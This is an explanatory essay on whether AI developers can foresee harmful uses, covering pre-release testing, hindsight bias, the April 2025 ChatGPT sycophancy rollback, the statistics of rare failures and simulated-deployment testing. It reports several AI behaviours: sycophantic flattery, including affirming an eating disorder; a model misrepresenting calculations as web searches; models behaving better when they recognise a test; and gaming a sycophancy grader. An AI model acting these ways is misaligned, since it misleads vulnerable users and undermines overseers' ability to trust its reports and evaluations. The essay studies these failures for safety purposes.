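# Whether AI developers can be expected to foresee harmful uses before journalists and outside users find them

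## What it means to say that a developer should have foreseen a harmful use

AI developers, the companies that build AI models and decide to release them, test the models before release and monitor how people use them afterwards. Journalists, researchers, campaigners and ordinary users still find harmful uses that the companies missed, or noticed but did not act on. A harmful use is one that injures someone, whether the user intends the harm or suffers it. Disputes in 2025 and 2026 concerned chatbots' replies to suicidal users, their conversations with children, sexualised images of real people and a mass shooter's ChatGPT account. In such disputes, critics commonly say that the developer should have foreseen the harm. That claim can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

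### From training to release

A chatbot starts as a large language model, a program that learns to continue text by practising on an enormous quantity of it. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can write fluently but has no settled way of answering questions and few limits on what it will produce. Post-training gives it a more settled way of answering and more limits. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its post-training procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about an update it had withdrawn for excessive flattery. Staff first train the model on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, and the company scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several measures, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

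Image models learn from pictures paired with descriptions, but they reach the public in a similar way. Developers usually add filters that check users' requests and the pictures the model produces. These filters are safeguards, meaning measures meant to stop a harmful use. Other safeguards include the refusals a model learns in training and bans on users' accounts.

Before releasing a model, developers evaluate it on a fixed set of test questions or tasks, scored the same way for each model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the September release of its model Claude Fable 5.1, describes a typical example. The company gave the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted how often the reply gave no help. The model gave no help in 94.67% of cases when testers reached it directly through its programming interface, and in 99.53% with the standing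 instructions that Anthropic adds on its consumer website. Test results for a model can therefore differ from the behaviour of the product people use. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, with the outer safeguards switched off, to see how the model behaved on its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built one set of these tests from real conversations that earlier models had handled poorly. This makes the tests demanding, but also weighted towards problems the company has already encountered.

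Red teaming is less scripted: people or programs deliberately try to make a system do harm, so that the developer can fix it. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests to try to obtain working attacks on software. Programs can search on a far larger scale. For GPT-5.6, an earlier model, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with a new model to see whether anything feels wrong, and gives it to a few users to compare their reactions.

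After release, the developer monitors how people use the system through automated and human review. According to *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), red teaming shows whether a system can do a given harmful thing at all, fixed tests and experiments show how well it does it, and monitoring shows whether anyone is using it that way. Journalists help detect such use, especially where anyone can download a model and run it out of the developer's sight. They are outside testers, as are the researchers, campaigners, auditors and users who find failures without working for the developer.

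All of this depends on somebody having thought of the harmful use. Goldstein and Sastry call the range of possible misuses almost endless, and suggest narrowing it by asking specialists, studying the misuse of earlier technology and reading existing lists of risks. But specialists sometimes guess wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

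### Three claims that people run together

Suppose that a newspaper reports that an image generator will produce a sexual picture of a real, named woman if the user describes the scene as a medical illustration. "They should have seen this coming" might mean any of the following:

- The developer could have predicted the kind of harm. A kind of harm is a general category, here sexual images of real people.
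- The developer could have found the specific failure, which is that the medical wording gets past the safeguards of this version of the product.
- The developer already knew and did not act.

Past incidents and published research can establish whether the kind of harm was predictable. It is harder to establish whether the company could have found the medical loophole, because that depends on tests it may never have run. Someone has to judge what a careful company would have tried and how likely the attempt was to succeed. Proof that the company knew has to come from inside the company, in messages, test results or complaints.

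One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Any developer of image generators can predict that some customers will try to make nude images of other people, but it may not predict the odd wording that produces them. A company might also fail to imagine a harm, learn of it from complaints in the week after launch, and leave the product unchanged for months. Its foresight may have been no worse than anyone else's, but it would deserve more blame than a company that searched hard and missed something. In public argument, people tend to treat evidence for the easiest claim as proof of the most serious one. They cite a document that lists a category of risk as proof that "they knew", when it may show only that the developer could name the category.

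### How far a maker's imagination should reach

Some harms go unpredicted because nobody tried hard enough to picture them. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) borrow the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, a forecaster cannot believe in a new possibility at all, while in a failure of imagination, the forecaster pictures the future in too little detail to see what it will be like. They thought AI researchers were prone to failures of imagination but in little danger of failures of nerve.

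Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that in 2020 began asking researchers to state the possible harmful effects of their work. Many researchers thought of harm as war or mass disaster and overlooked injury to individuals. Some placed the responsibility on ill-intentioned users or on careless engineers who would apply the work later. Others used the statement to promote their work, or declared that their method would have no bad consequences for society. The sample was small and limited to papers online before a workshop deadline, and the papers described methods rather than products on sale, so it cannot show how common these habits are inside companies.

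Boyarskaya and colleagues propose practical steps for anticipating harm. They want designers to ask who might suffer, including people who never use the system but whom it rates, ranks or depicts, and then to consult those people and specialists such as social workers. They also want designers to consider how others might repurpose a tool, and give the example of software built to judge the mood of product reviews, which others later used to predict suicidal intent. If these inquiries would have revealed a harm, "nobody thought of it" is a weak defence. But they also cite David Collingridge's 1982 dilemma that a technology's social effects are hard to predict while it is young and easy to change, and by the time the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive.

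Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, hold that makers of civilian AI that ends up in armed conflict are responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, even if they never intended them. A use is reasonably foreseeable if a careful developer, with the knowledge available at the time, should have expected it. A person can therefore be responsible for a result he did not foresee, as long as he could have foreseen it. For example, someone who throws a rock at another person's head is responsible for the injury even if he refuses to think about where the rock will land. But if an evil inventor has built a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, and you have never heard of it, you are not to blame for the death.

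Trusilo and Danks treat the military use of civilian AI as foreseeable, even if developers don't intend it. Palantir had already demonstrated a battlefield assistant that ran on a freely available language model from EleutherAI, and nothing suggests that EleutherAI had built the model for war. Developers can lessen their responsibility for such use by testing a model from several points of view, marking it so that others can trace it, and monitoring for its use in conflict.

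Trusilo and Danks do not define "reasonable" precisely, and say they don't need to for their purpose, since almost any AI system could be used in a conflict. The definition matters more in other cases, because whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Every harm was foreseeable if the description is as broad as "someone will misuse this", but hardly any was if the description includes every detail. Their argument gives good grounds for expecting a developer to foresee the general kind of harm, but much weaker grounds for concluding that the developer could have found a particular failure.

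### Why the outcome distorts the judgment

People who judge a developer after the event know how things turned out, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once one knows that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic experiments from 1975. Students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that stated one of the endings as fact, whether or not it was true. Students who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had also read that the British won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, across four different stories, students who had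 read an ending rated it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In a different experiment, students who knew the ending guessed how others who didn't know it had answered, and overshot by 8.7 points. Judging what a company's staff should have thought before a launch is much the same task.

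Later attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists a success with 890 participants in 2021 and failures in 2024 and 2025. But there is evidence for hindsight bias beyond Fischhoff's students, since other researchers have found it in surgeons, physicians and nurses.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence, legal fault for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Under a well-known American formula, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability of that harm. In the study's scenario, a city could pay $100,000 a year for someone to operate a drawbridge in winter to prevent a flood that would cost $1,000,000. By the formula, the operator was worth hiring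 if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. The 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, heard practically identical testimony. Some heard it at a planning meeting before any flood, and the rest heard it at a trial after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had ruined a bakery's property.

| What participants decided | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before any flood: the city should hire the operator | 6 of 25 | 24% |
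| After the flood: the city was liable for not hiring one | 15 of 26 | 58% |
| After the flood, with a warning from the judge about hindsight | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The judge had told the last group to think of all the ways events might have gone differently, but this had almost no effect. More recently, in *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) reported promising results from a different jury instruction. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged weaknesses in their study. Their jurors were students who decided alone, and a trial invites blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. They also acknowledged that the planners might have been the ones in error, if people underestimate the risk of events that have not happened yet. This matters for AI companies because, as Goldstein and Sastry point out, staff may play down risks when they believe the company wants to ship, so a low risk estimate made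 before launch is not a neutral standard either.

Hindsight bias consistently works against a developer under scrutiny. Hardly anyone investigates the many risks that came to nothing, so those who judge the developer nearly always know of a bad outcome, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. "Outcome bias", a related error described in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, adds to the effect by leading people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless.

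The outcome should still count in judging what a developer should have foreseen. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, points out that what happened can be evidence of how likely it was beforehand. If hundreds of users find the same failure on the first day with plainly worded requests, a tester would probably have found it too. The developer has a better excuse if one specialist finds it after thousands of attempts.

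### Evidence from before the event

The best check on hindsight is a document written before the harm occurred, because its author did not know the outcome. Memory is much less reliable, even when the witness is honest. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When asked later to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

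Release documents sometimes contain this sort of evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic recorded "some regressions" in how its new models responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and said that revised instructions on its website had largely dealt with them. If harm of that kind comes to light, this record will show that the company had seen the weakness. But documents can mislead, because companies choose what to publish and lawyers choose which emails to put before a court. We also learn little about any one risk from a list of every conceivable one. A dated test result that reached somebody who could delay the launch is much stronger evidence.

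Four questions, put to every case in the same order, keep the claims apart:

1. Was the kind of harm known before release? Earlier incidents, published research and the developer's own rules count as evidence, provided that they describe the harm closely enough to have guided a test.
2. Would an ordinary test have found the failure? The number of attempts that outsiders needed, and how plainly they worded their requests, give some indication.
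3. Who inside the company knew what, and when? A worry that one engineer mentioned to a colleague differs from a warning that reached the people who approved the release.
4. How long passed between the first signal and action? The count should start from a test result, complaint or flagged account that stood out at the time, since after the event almost any stray remark can look like a warning.

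## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. Nobody had attacked the system or tried to misuse it. OpenAI then published an unusually detailed account of its mistake, including the checks the update had passed and what some testers had thought of it before its release.

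The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users complained almost at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and feedback. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with the user's messages. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

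AI researchers call this fault sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Unearned praise is its mildest form. OpenAI admitted that the April model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Bloomberg found a case, retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

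### How users' ratings may have tipped the balance

OpenAI combines several signals to score a model's answers in post-training. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

Some invented numbers show how this could change a model's behaviour. Suppose that the main signal scores a frank answer two points above a flattering one, and that users' ratings put the flattering one three points ahead. If the ratings carry a quarter of the total weight, the frank answer wins by 1.5 to 0.75. If they carry half, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1, although the scores themselves haven't changed. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that something similar had happened. The new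 signal, together with changes to ChatGPT's memory and more recent training data, had weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that staff concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Later research complicates this explanation by suggesting that sycophancy may start well before a model is trained on users' thumbs-up ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small models whose makers publish their intermediate versions. After learning only from example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after the next stage, which trains on people's preferences between answers. That stage raised the score in only four of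 nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that people's preferences reward agreement unevenly, and often where the user is right. These findings are still compatible with OpenAI's account, because a training signal can hold sycophancy in check only if the model already tends toward it.

### What researchers and OpenAI already knew

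Researchers had described this kind of harm before the release. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested that models trained on human approval would learn to give flawed answers that pleased the people judging them. Sharma and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 on five assistants, including two of OpenAI's. They asked for comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, and found that the assistants were more positive if the user claimed to have written the text or to like it. They also challenged correct answers by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

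Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a person would prefer, though people also rewarded truthfulness. The finding was an early warning about training on users' ratings, and the researchers published their test questions 18 months before OpenAI's update. The questions about feedback on a user's own work tested for something close to what went wrong in April. None of the questions covered encouragement of anger or impulsive decisions, so OpenAI would have had to write its own tests for those.

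OpenAI had good reason to test for sycophancy, because its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) that the rules had an entire section on sycophancy. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But it did not yet have a sycophancy test that updates had to pass before release.

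### The checks that the update passed

OpenAI described four kinds of check, all of which took place before the full release.

Offline evaluations are fixed sets of questions that cover mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The April update's results were generally good, including those for behaviour. But none of the sets was designed to track sycophancy, so a model can do well on them and still flatter users.

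The safety evaluations that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also examined answers about topics such as suicide and health. A person who asks for an honest opinion and gets flattery has no malicious intent for such a test to detect. OpenAI did measure some other behavioural faults, such as deception, but mainly to track progress. It reserved red teaming for the most advanced models and risky new products, so a personality update to a year-old model would probably not have qualified.

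Some of the experienced staff who do "vibe checks" by chatting with each new model said that the April one felt "slightly off". According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The staff had noticed a symptom, but the company did not follow up with a test that could have identified the problem.

In a small A/B test, the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it, judging by how their ratings and habits compared with those of people using the old one. Although small trials can miss rare failures, a larger one would not have helped here, because the company was measuring the wrong thing. It had used thumbs-up ratings as part of both training the model and judging it. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in such a trial, and the result would look like independent confirmation.

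An ordinary test for sycophancy would probably have found the problem. Users found it within a weekend by asking plain questions about their own ideas, without specialist knowledge or tricks. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, agrees that OpenAI should have had such tests, but asks what they would have shown. Scoring flattery requires deciding how much is too much, and a comparison with the previous version helps only if that version was acceptable. The March version, which OpenAI was about to restore, may not have been. On Sunday 27 April, the day before the withdrawal began, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model sycophantic, which included the March update.

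### The decision to launch

The managers who approved the release had favourable numbers from the offline evaluations and the user trial, but some expert testers had misgivings. OpenAI says that it launched because of the positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over the testers.

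Releasing the update despite testers' doubts looks like an obvious mistake now, but it may not have been obvious then. OpenAI had made several major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and outsiders do not know how often testers had voiced similar doubts about versions that turned out well. If they did so every time, the warning carried little information. Still, OpenAI could have delayed the release for a few days to find out what felt wrong, for instance by asking the old and new versions for opinions on bad plans. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the release was urgent.

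How much the company knew is in dispute. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found the new version too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees said that the team had opened a channel on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, to discuss its sycophancy. If so, some staff had identified the problem by name before the launch. The two accounts can both be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. Many of the newspaper's sources spoke anonymously and the messages are not public, so it is unclear who read them.

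Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a commercial reason to trust the trial. Four employees said that people who tried the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, and that return rate had become an important measure of success. By this account, the launch team got a result it wanted from a test that could not distinguish a more useful chatbot from a more flattering one.

### Whether release is a fair way to learn

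OpenAI concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps to reveal the rest. Learning from real use was already company policy. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends "iterative deployment", which means releasing gradually more capable systems and studying what happens. Fortune (2025) summarised the cycle that March as releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and refining its safety measures.

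OpenAI releases models frequently because it does not think anyone can work out from theory alone how an AI system will fail. It argues that if it kept each model in the laboratory until it seemed perfect, staff would see few of the situations that users create, and the public would one day face a far more powerful system with no experience of weaker ones. In its view, frequent releases expose problems while the systems are less capable and give society time to adapt. The April case gives this argument some support, since users noticed in a weekend what the formal checks had missed, and the company could reverse the change for everyone at once. OpenAI also learned how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it said it had seen much less of a year earlier.

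But when OpenAI learns about a model's faults by releasing it, its users bear the risk. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, it did not announce it in advance and gave too little detail in its release notes. People who asked ChatGPT about their health or their marriage that weekend had no way of knowing that the update had changed its answers. Each model differed only a little from the last, but OpenAI expanded this update from a small trial to every user in two days. Its own policy mentions more cautious ways to release riskier systems, such as limiting them to trusted users. Volunteers who knew they were testing a new version could have raised many of the same complaints.

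Learning from release also depends on harmed users speaking up, and OpenAI was much more likely to hear from users the update irritated than from those it endangered. People who found the flattery absurd posted examples online, but a lonely or deluded user who welcomed it had no reason to complain and might well have given it a thumbs-up. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

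The speed of OpenAI's response depends on whether it is measured from the update's full release or from earlier warnings. OpenAI changed the system prompt about two days after the full release and finished withdrawing the update after about four, which is fast. But in March Altman and other leaders had received a stream of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later said that the emails had put the new behaviour "on our radar". In April OpenAI went back to the March version, partly to keep that version's gains in mathematics and coding, and it did not replace it with a markedly less validating default model until August, about five months after the emails.

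The *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The April update cannot account for all of these cases, because it was in use for only a few days. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, after users of a companion app built on OpenAI's technology became dependent on their chatbots, she had tested how the technology answered vulnerable people and found that it sometimes gave them disturbing guidance.

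### What OpenAI changed, and how sycophancy has been tested since

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

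GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first large test of these promises. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how sycophantic models were when replying to a fixed set of messages resembling real conversations, with lower scores being better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were less common from the fast version than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These large improvements show that sycophancy can be measured by quite conventional methods.

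GPT-5's sycophancy scores call for some caution, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model trained that way may learn to avoid only the flattery that a grader recognises. Adler raised this worry in April. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 release, repeats it but accepts that subtler flattery is better than the earlier kind in the short term.

Other tests in 2025 showed that having an evaluation does not guarantee a good result. Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that several models were sycophantic when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models in early summer 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4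 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tended to agree with users who seemed delusional, especially in longer conversations. In October OpenAI updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards for users in distress.

The commercial pressure continued. That same month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

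Sycophancy was still common in some models in November 2026. The three small models that Yang and colleagues tested sided with the user's stated opinion in more than 90% of the answers that took a clear position. When a user disputed a correct answer about mathematics or medicine, the models abandoned it in 43% to 68% of cases.

OpenAI's card for the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 has no separate section on sycophancy, but it reports tests of a related danger, in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In the self-harm conversations, which OpenAI designed to be difficult, 90.1% of messages from the version for paying users complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the previous default model. Trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI released the update, published the conflicting results,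 and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

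## How much testing before release can find

OpenAI could probably have found the April 2025 flattery problem with a short list of plain questions. Other failures are so rare that a developer can run thousands of tests without seeing one, then see them every day once the public is using the model.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of the questions it receives. A randomly chosen question then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent questions all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is therefore

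1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding it, but a billion uses should produce it about 1,000 times. A popular product can reach a billion uses very quickly. People query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 100 tests | In 10,000 tests | In 1,000,000 tests | Expected failures in a billion uses |
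|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | 1,000 |

A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If a system fails at rate p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. Drug regulators also use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

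By this rule, if 10,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower. To lower the limit to one in a million, a developer would need three million tests without a failure.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same mix of questions as real use, and that somebody recognises a failure when it appears. Testing 10,000 rewordings of one question reveals much less than testing 10,000 different questions. Red teams deliberately depart from the usual mix by choosing questions that are likely to make the model fail, which improves their chance of finding a failure but leaves them unable to say how often ordinary users will encounter it.

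A chatbot can answer the same question safely today and harmfully tomorrow, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models that anyone can download. When the models always picked the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Innocent rewording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer a hundredfold or more. A developer that asks each question once will miss most of the harmful answers that a determined user could get by asking repeatedly.

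### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A developer may still be able to estimate the risk of a failure that its tests never produced. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, starts from the fact that two queries can both get refusals in a test even though one would get a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour.

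The queries most likely to produce a harmful answer matter most. If 999 of 1,000 queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing one and the last has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the last query accounts for almost all of the risk. An attacker who discovers that query can repeat it or pass it on, and testing a typical query would not reveal that it exists.

Jones and colleagues found that as the number of queries grows, the riskiest among them becomes more dangerous in a fairly regular way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in every 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and the riskiest reaches one in 100,000 (10^−5). Going from the riskiest query in 100 to the riskiest in 1,000 shrinks the exponent, ignoring its minus sign, from 6 to 5, or by one-sixth. If every further tenfold increase in queries also shrinks it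 by one-sixth, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have an exponent of about 4.17, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 3.47. That last query would produce a harmful answer about once in 3,000 tries, although no query in the test did so more than once in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the planned release. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate things like the worst flood in a century, gives some reason to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one.

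To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous topics. They used small sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to represent testing, and separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to represent real use. From each small set, they predicted the highest elicitation probability in a large one. They also tried a simpler method, which assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve and estimates the extremes from its average and spread.

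Extending the line gave a forecast within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false reassurance. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A developer could use a forecast like this to learn that a model with no failures in testing is likely to fail after release, but the forecast is too rough to support a promise about the failure rate.

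Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller trial, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for useful content. The forecasts in that trial were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts. The models, from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, are now several generations old. The 90,000 queries are also a tiny number compared with real use, which the researchers lacked the resources to simulate.

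### When the test questions are the wrong ones

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their "real" queries from the same source. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it, so real queries may differ from test queries in practice.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined how the forecast goes wrong. In one experiment, a simple program had to find its way across a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. A test of 96 layouts usually contained none of these, whereas the 1,920 layouts that stood for real use almost always contained at least one. A forecast based on the easy layouts alone is likely to be too low. They also took toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with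 an offensive word. This forecast was also too low, for all eleven models tested.

The researchers corrected much of the error by training the models to fail in a more predictable pattern, which cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments. But they tested the trained models only on kinds of task included in the training, so the method still depends on someone knowing which kinds to include.

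Even a perfect forecasting method would fail for a use that nobody has thought of. The p in the formula depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. If testers never ask a certain kind of question, they will find no failures on it, even if they run ten times as many tests. Someone has to think of the missing questions, or real users have to ask them.

### Testing on conversations that people have already had

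OpenAI already tested new models on difficult past conversations, and it now also tests them on an ordinary sample of past conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Other models grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and search them for new kinds. After release, the company repeats the measurement on real conversations with the model to see how accurate its predictions were.

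Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared it with OpenAI's usual tests for forbidden content, which use only difficult conversations. When the real rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation had predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests, which is little better than chance. OpenAI warns in its card for GPT-5.6 that the error rates in these tests do not represent average use.

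The simulation's estimates of how often a failure would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the only model for which the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that failure rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more accurate than that assumption for the failures whose rates did change.

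Williams and colleagues' worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute their large errors mostly to technical differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can reduce, and only slightly to changes in what users asked.

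Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find a failure nobody had predicted. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found it without anyone having written a test for it in advance. This was a fairly common failure, and the only new one they knew of in the period, so it is weak evidence of how many subtler ones the search would miss. Past conversations can reveal a new failure in an old kind of use, but not a new kind of use. For example, if a company adds a tool for editing photographs, its old conversations contain no requests to edit photographs.

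Models are also less likely to recognise a replayed conversation as a test. They often recognise ordinary tests and may behave better in them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about the same share of simulated ones.

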